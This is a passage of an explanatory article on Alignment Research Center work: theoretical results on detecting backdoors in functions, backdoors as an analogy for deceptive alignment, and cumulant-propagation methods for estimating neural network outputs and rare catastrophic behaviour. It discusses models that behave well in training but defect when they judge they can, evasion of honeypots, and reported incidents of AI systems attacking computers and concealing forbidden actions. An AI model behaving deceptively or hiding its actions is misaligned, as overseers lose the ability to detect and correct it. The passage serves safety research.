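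A larger sample makes the predictions more accurate but is more likely to include inputs on which the backdoor has changed the output. Christiano and his co-authors use about 1/(5ε) inputs, so that at most a fifth of the samples contain such an input. In the example where the backdoor changes the output on one input in a million, that is 200,000 inputs, enough to predict the output with an error rate of at most 0.5%. They adapted the method from a 2022 paper by Steve Hanneke and others on poisoned training data.

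Instead of learning a new function from samples, the defender can pick a random function from the neighbourhood of the suspect one, with closer functions more likely, and check whether it gives the same output. The guarantee is worse by a logarithmic factor, but Christiano and his co-authors thought strategies of this kind were more promising against real backdoors, partly because they may take less computation to approximate.

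### Defence in limited time

The best general prediction method takes exponential time, but for some classes a defender can work in polynomial time, the usual standard for an efficient algorithm. In PAC learning, a formal model of learning, an algorithm must with high probability find a nearly correct rule from random examples. If a class has an efficient PAC learning algorithm, the defender can use it in the voting method, so any class that can be learned efficiently can also be defended efficiently.

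The converse is false, at least in a model where programs can consult a shared source of random answers. The counterexample is a set of 2ⁿ functions whose outputs are all random. No efficient algorithm can learn one of them from examples. But any two of them differ on about half of inputs, so the attacker can't find a backdoored function close enough to the original, and the defender wins by never raising an alarm. Christiano and his co-authors called the example unsatisfying because it makes detection trivial. They also gave a version in which each function may have one exception written into its description. Backdoors then exist, but the defender can find them by checking whether the input is the exception.

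Efficient defence is impossible for polynomial-size Boolean circuits, which are essentially as expressive as neural networks, if two cryptographic assumptions hold. The first is that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The second is that there is efficient indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling circuits so that no efficient algorithm can tell apart the scrambled versions of two circuits that have the same size and behave identically. An attacker can then change a circuit's output on the trigger alone, and an efficient defender can do only negligibly better than guessing.

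Decision trees are a more encouraging case. A decision tree tests one input bit at a time and branches on the answer until it reaches a leaf with the output. If the inputs are uniformly random, the defender only needs to check how deep that leaf is.

A random input reaches any particular leaf at depth 30 with probability 2⁻³⁰, assuming that no path tests the same bit twice. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input reaches depth 30 or more with probability at most 1,000/2³⁰, which is less than one in a million. Suppose the trigger reaches depth a in the original tree and depth b in the backdoored one. At least a fraction 2^−(a+b) of all inputs follow the same two paths, and the trees disagree on every one of them. If the trees may disagree on at most 2⁻⁶⁰ of inputs, a + b must be at least 60, so the trigger must reach depth 30 or more in at least one tree. It almost certainly doesn't do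 so in the original, because it was drawn at random after the attacker chose that tree. The defender can therefore flag any input that reaches depth 30 or more, with less than a one-in-a-million chance of error whether or not the tree has a backdoor.

This takes no longer than running the tree once and requires no other inputs. Christiano and his co-authors call such a defence mechanistic because it uses how the function computes its output. They found this defence hard to extend. In a Boolean formula, looking for a gate that receives an unusual combination of inputs can fail to catch a trigger. Thomas Read found a backdoored formula that differs from the original on only one input, yet every gate in it receives every combination at least one time in eight on random inputs. A defender would probably have to rewrite the formula before looking for an unusual combination.

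Their main open question was whether efficient defence is possible for polynomial-size circuits of logarithmic depth. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can learn this class, so a positive answer would give a natural example of a class that is easy to defend but hard to learn. The paper lacks such an example. The question still appears to be open as of December 2026.

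### The analogy with deceptive alignment

The four authors studied backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training but would act differently when it judges that it can. The original function corresponds to a fully cooperative model, the backdoored function to a deceptive one, and the trigger to an input that reveals to the model that it is no longer in training. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* explains that the analogy treats the training process as if it were the attacker, which is a worst-case assumption.

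ARC doubted that the voting defence would carry over to deceptive models, so the theorem offers little reassurance about them. The defender can win exactly when ε is small, and it should be small here, because training would probably remove the deception if the deceptive and cooperative models often disagreed during training. But the defence works because the trigger is random and so is unlikely to turn up in the samples, whereas a deceptive model would decide when to defect by reasoning about its situation. Training a replacement could also produce another deceptive model, for the same reasons as the first.

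The negative result also carries over imperfectly. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce the attacker's cryptographic construction, though trained networks are already hard for researchers to understand. But developers can watch the whole training process, whereas the defender in the game sees only the finished function. In an October 2024 talk, *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, Hilton noted that the attacker's construction relies on a secret key and that a defender who knew the key could win. He suggested studying the training data and the model during training to see when something like a backdoor appears.

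The four authors considered mechanistic defences more promising, because a method that could detect how a model concludes that it is in training might work regardless of how the deception arose. They had few examples of such methods, and ARC's later work on mechanistic estimates is partly an attempt to develop them.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, working at the same time as the ARC group, studied a different version of the problem in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2025), where the defender tries to remove a backdoor's effect without detecting the backdoor. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) explain that the method exploits structure in the data. For example, if f is linear, then f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) for any r, so a defender can replace a suspicious input with two that look random. An attacker can't reliably corrupt the model's outputs on such inputs without making the model worse overall.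 The efficient versions of the method cover functions close to linear or polynomial, which leaves out most of what neural networks do.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) restricts the attacker to corrupting the training data, a variant that ARC had also suggested. It shows that a defender can efficiently reconstruct the rule for which inputs are triggers if that rule belongs to an efficiently learnable class. The number of examples required grows roughly in proportion to the class's VC dimension. However, the defender needs examples already labelled as triggers or ordinary inputs, which nobody would have for a deceptive model.

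## Estimating a neural network's behaviour without running it

ARC wants to extend mechanistic methods such as the decision-tree defence to neural networks, and has begun with the simpler question of what a given network outputs on average. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) answered this for certain networks with random weights in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. Lecomte, Wilson Wu, Mike Winer and George Robinson are joint first authors, and Hilton and Christiano are joint senior authors, so it is hard to tell which ideas were Lecomte's.

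### The matching sampling principle

The usual way to estimate such an average is Monte Carlo sampling, running the network on many random inputs and averaging the results. This works on any network, but making the estimate ten times more accurate takes a hundred times as many samples. It also fails for rare events. If a network does something disastrous on one input in a billion, a million samples will almost certainly miss it.

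ARC's alternative goes back to *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), in which Christiano, Neyman and Xu asked whether there is a general framework for estimating quantities by deduction. The presumption is that two quantities are independent unless someone has pointed out a connection. Mathematicians reason this way about twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2. Near one billion, about one number in 21 is prime. If x and x + 2 were prime independently of each other, about one x in 430 would start a pair. Mathematicians can improve this estimate by accounting for connections such as x and x + 2 being either both odd or both even.

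Neyman gave the research a measurable target in *Competing with sampling*, a November 2025 Alignment Research Center post with Lecomte as second author. Suppose a detector classifies a model's output as catastrophic only if three conditions hold. Each holds on one input in a million, and someone who understands the model can tell that they are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this probability by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, whereas estimating the three conditions separately would take about three million.

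The matching sampling principle is ARC's working hypothesis that, for every type of network, some mechanistic estimate is at least as accurate as sampling with the same amount of computation, provided that the estimator also receives a short explanation of the network's structure. The explanation can be at most about as long as the list of weights, and humans don't need to be able to read it. Because an explanation could just contain the answer, the full version of the principle requires a single explanation to work for many randomly chosen questions about the network.

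Nobody has formally defined "mechanistic", but Neyman gave an example of what it excludes. Suppose a rough argument suggests that a function of 20 bits outputs 0 on average, but it outputs 1 on all hundred inputs that someone tries. Sampling gives an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator counts only the hundred outputs it has checked and returns 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001. This is a terrible estimate if the function always outputs 1, but Neyman believes that a short explanation would then exist, and the estimator should have received it. The rule, though counterintuitive, makes sense for a deceptive model, which may behave well on every input that anyone tests.

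The principle is limited to matching sampling, because some behaviour is effectively random and nothing much better is possible. ARC hopes for larger gains on trained networks, which have more structure. Wu and colleagues call the conjecture bold. It would imply, for example, that it is possible to estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another by reasoning about the rules and the networks' strategies, without having them play.

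### How cumulant propagation works

The networks in the 2026 paper are multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with n neurons in every layer. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's values by a matrix of weights, then applies an activation function, usually ReLU, to each result. The inputs are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1, and the weights are random with variance 2/n. The algorithm takes the weights of one network and estimates its average output over all inputs. Most earlier theory about wide random networks instead fixes the input and averages over networks.

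Christiano, Neyman and Xu had introduced the basic method, cumulant propagation, in 2022. It describes the whole distribution by its cumulants and passes these from layer to layer, instead of passing individual inputs. First-order cumulants are the means, and second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order measure how far a distribution departs from a normal one, for which they are all zero. Because the inputs are independent standard normal variables, their variances are all 1 and their other cumulants are all 0.

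The algorithm computes exactly how multiplying by a weight matrix W changes the cumulants. The vector of means μ becomes Wμ, and the covariance matrix Σ becomes WΣWᵀ. A third-order cumulant involves three neurons, so the algorithm applies W three times, and likewise for higher orders. In the first layer, the variance of a neuron's input is the sum of n squared weights that average 2/n, so it is about 2.

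The activation function is harder, because ReLU isn't linear. Take a neuron whose input z is normal with mean 0 and variance 2. ReLU replaces the negative half of the values with 0, and the mean of what remains is

E[ReLU(z)] = √2/√(2π) ≈ 0.56.

ReLU sets half the values to 0, which lowers the mean square from 2 to 1, so the variance becomes 1 − 0.56² ≈ 0.68.

To find how two neurons vary together, the algorithm uses a Hermite expansion, which writes the activation function as a sum of polynomials suited to normal variables. It is the counterpart of the Fourier expansion that Lecomte used for formulas with true-or-false inputs. For this neuron it begins

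ReLU(z) ≈ 0.56 + 0.5z + 0.14(z² − 2).

Suppose two such neurons have a covariance of 0.1 before ReLU. The linear terms contribute 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.025 to their covariance after ReLU. The quadratic terms add only about 0.0004, because their contribution depends on the square of the original covariance. Covariances between different neurons are typically of order 1/√n, so in a wide network the later terms soon become negligible and the algorithm can drop them.

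The same shortcut fails for a neuron's variance, which is its covariance with itself. The linear term alone would give 0.5 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.5 instead of 0.68, and a wider network would have the same problem. Wu and colleagues fix this by also expanding powers of the activation function, which gives the exact variance in this example. When they removed this correction and another one, the error no longer shrank as the networks became wider. Other researchers had already propagated means and covariances through networks, so much of the novelty is in such corrections, the extension to higher orders and the error analysis.

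After ReLU, the values are no longer normal. But each neuron in the next layer adds up n of them with random weights, and by the central limit theorem such sums are close to normal when n is large. The higher-order cumulants measure how far the sums still differ from normal. The algorithm tracks cumulants up to some order K, discards nearly everything above it, and repeats the two steps until it reaches the output, where it returns the estimated means.

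A larger K is usually more accurate in a wide network, but takes more time and memory. At width 256, a full table of covariances has 65,536 entries, a third-order table has almost 17 million and a fourth-order table has more than 4 billion. For K of 3 or more, a factorized version of the algorithm stores the largest table in a compressed form and gets the same answer faster, by a factor of about n if the network is wide enough.

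### Results on random networks

For example, when K = 2, propagating covariances takes about as much computation as running the network on a number of samples proportional to n, but its squared error shrinks like 1/n². Sampling would need on the order of n² samples to match that.

Wu and colleagues proved a general version. For a fixed number of layers, their best algorithm achieves a mean squared error of order ε² in time of order n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for sampling. The proof requires ε² to shrink like 1/nᵏ for some k of at least 2. It also covers only polynomial activation functions, not ReLU, though they believe more work would extend it.

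They therefore tested ReLU networks directly, using about 17 billion samples per network to establish the true averages. At width 256 with 4 hidden layers, their best algorithms beat sampling for amounts of computation spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. With 2 hidden layers, the factor was around 1,000. Quasi-Monte Carlo, which spreads its samples more evenly, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10.

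The result on rare events matters more for ARC's purposes. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a function that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so that the average output was a small probability. With a budget of about 5,700 samples, Monte Carlo sampling does worse than always answering zero once the probability falls below roughly 1 in 5,700. With about the same computation, cumulant propagation with K = 3 had a relative error under 30% at probabilities a hundred times smaller, and it remained more accurate than every alternative until probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller. Third-order cumulants were essential because a normal distribution with the right mean and variance describes the tails badly.

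They also used the estimates for training. In distillation, a "student" network learns to imitate a "teacher". Here the teacher was a random network of width 16 and the student had width 8. They used cumulant propagation to estimate the average squared difference between the two networks' outputs, and adjusted the student's weights to reduce the estimate. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training on samples. One possible reason is that sampling errors vary randomly from step to step and partly cancel, while the mechanistic estimate is biased and may repeatedly push the student the wrong way. Another is that the student stops being a random network as soon as it starts to learn.

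### Trained networks, depth and the public challenge

The restriction to random weights is the most serious limitation, because the networks people use are trained. In the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, Hilton compares the result to part of the base case of a proof by induction. Every network starts with random weights, so the "inductive step" would be a way to update the explanation each time training changes them. The present algorithm can't do this. Training may make particular high-order cumulants important, and the algorithm would discard them. One idea is to describe trained weights as a random draw from a more structured distribution, but Hilton doesn't think this works quite as stated.

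By November 2025, ARC had made partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where training changes only the second layer of weights. Even for these networks, the researchers didn't expect cumulant propagation to work and were developing a different method.

Speed is a lesser problem. The comparisons with sampling are based on the number of arithmetic operations, but ARC's algorithms often take longer to run. Wu and colleagues attribute this to a small share of the operations that their Python code handles inefficiently, and they expect better programming to remove most of the slowdown. That is plausible, since the algorithms still run faster than sampling on networks with 2 hidden layers.

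Deep networks are harder to handle. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error is at most proportional to (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers, whereas sampling's error doesn't grow with depth. At width 256 with 8 hidden layers, their algorithm already did worse than sampling at K = 4. They believe a better algorithm could avoid this problem, but they don't have one.

In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, Hilton, Christiano and Wu (2026) invited the public to improve on their methods in a contest run with AIcrowd, a platform for machine learning competitions. The warm-up round used networks of width 256 with 8 hidden layers. Phase 1 kept the width but raised the depth to 32, and allowed enough computation for about 64,000 samples per network.

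Sampling did better there. The best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of it, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. In *Separate-Universe Response Closure for Deep ReLU Networks*, Cipo reported that ARC's K = 3 algorithm had more than ten times the squared error of plain Monte Carlo at layer 32, while K = 4 would have needed roughly a hundred times the budget. Cipo's team used a technique from cosmology to approximate the fourth-order cumulants with less computation. This cut the K = 3 error by 77%, but the error was still almost three times that of plain Monte Carlo.

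Another entrant, Keenan Pepper of the company AE Studio, tried to find out why. Pepper's report, *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations* (2026), whose text was written by the AI model Claude Opus 5, describes a method that combined cumulants with learned corrections and still did worse than sampling. When Pepper supplied the true third- and fourth-order cumulants of each individual neuron, the error fell by a factor of 500. So the formula that turns cumulants into means works well even at this depth, and the difficulty is obtaining accurate cumulants. A full third-order table would have required 1.4 to 3.4 times the entire compute budget, and the substitute that needed less computation was much less accurate. Pepper concluded that this family of methods could not close the remaining gap.

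The theorem fixes the depth and lets the width grow, so these losses don't contradict it. By the conjectured formula, going from 4 layers to 32 at the same width could multiply the K = 3 error by 512. But the losses do show that the advantage disappears at a depth far from extreme. For Phase 2, the organisers chose a width of 1,024 and a depth of 16 to give cumulant methods a better chance. The ratio of depth to width is the same as in the 4-layer networks where ARC's algorithm had won, though AIcrowd still expected depth to be a challenge. Phase 2 offered $100,000 in prizes on top of $50,000 for Phase 1, and submissions closed on 17 October 2026.

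### The case for the research

ARC is interested in averages because running a deceptively aligned model may not expose its deception. AIcrowd warns on the contest page that a sufficiently capable system is unlikely to fall for "honey-pots", situations that tempt it to misbehave. If developers could estimate the probability of catastrophic behaviour from a model's weights, they could use what ARC calls mechanistic training to reduce that probability without having seen a catastrophe.

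Most of the plan is still missing. Besides good estimators, Winer says it needs a way to detect structure as training adds it, a way to handle real-world inputs that no formula describes, and a definition of the behaviour to aim for. Watching the training process is partly a response to the obfuscation result in the backdoor paper, since following the structure as it forms might avoid the need to undo any obfuscation later. But Winer says ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning structure into a better estimate, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

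Christiano argued in *Returning to ARC* that the research was worth pursuing anyway, on the basis of two bets. The first is that everything a computation does has an explanation, as mathematicians and physicists generally assume in their own fields. Researchers can currently measure how often a language model solves a certain kind of maths problem, but they can't derive the rate from how the model works. Christiano attributes this to complexity and thinks the explanation very probably exists. The second bet is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the behaviour, which training does automatically. He gives the second bet less than even odds.

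Christiano, speaking for himself and not for Lecomte, gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete. Those goals are efficient, automatic explanations of trained models that also work with real-world data and can be used to answer questions that can't be answered by sampling. He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years could reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%. If the plan is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

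Part of the argument is that ARC would be a backup. Christiano puts the chance that existing alignment and control methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman at 20–30%. A commenter objected that current models are already misaligned, so it made little sense to say existing methods would work in the other 70–80% of cases. Christiano replied that he meant getting competitive work out of an AI system without a takeover. He also conceded one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC, which is that existing methods might be good enough in principle but developers might still fail to apply them well. Better use of those methods would then help more than a new theory.

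Some of the largest interpretability teams have moved towards work meant to produce useful results sooner. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress directly. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar change at Anthropic over the previous year. Anthropic's team used to aim to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models for misaligned thoughts that they don't put into words and investigating the causes of bad behaviour.

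Those teams wanted explanations that people could understand, and ARC doesn't, so this isn't direct evidence against ARC's approach. Still, Christiano considers ambitious interpretability research similar enough to ARC's to judge in the same way, though he thinks ARC's is significantly more likely to succeed. Lindsey's reasons for the change include recent incidents in which AI systems attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions. ARC's methods can't yet help investigate such incidents because they don't work on the trained models involved.
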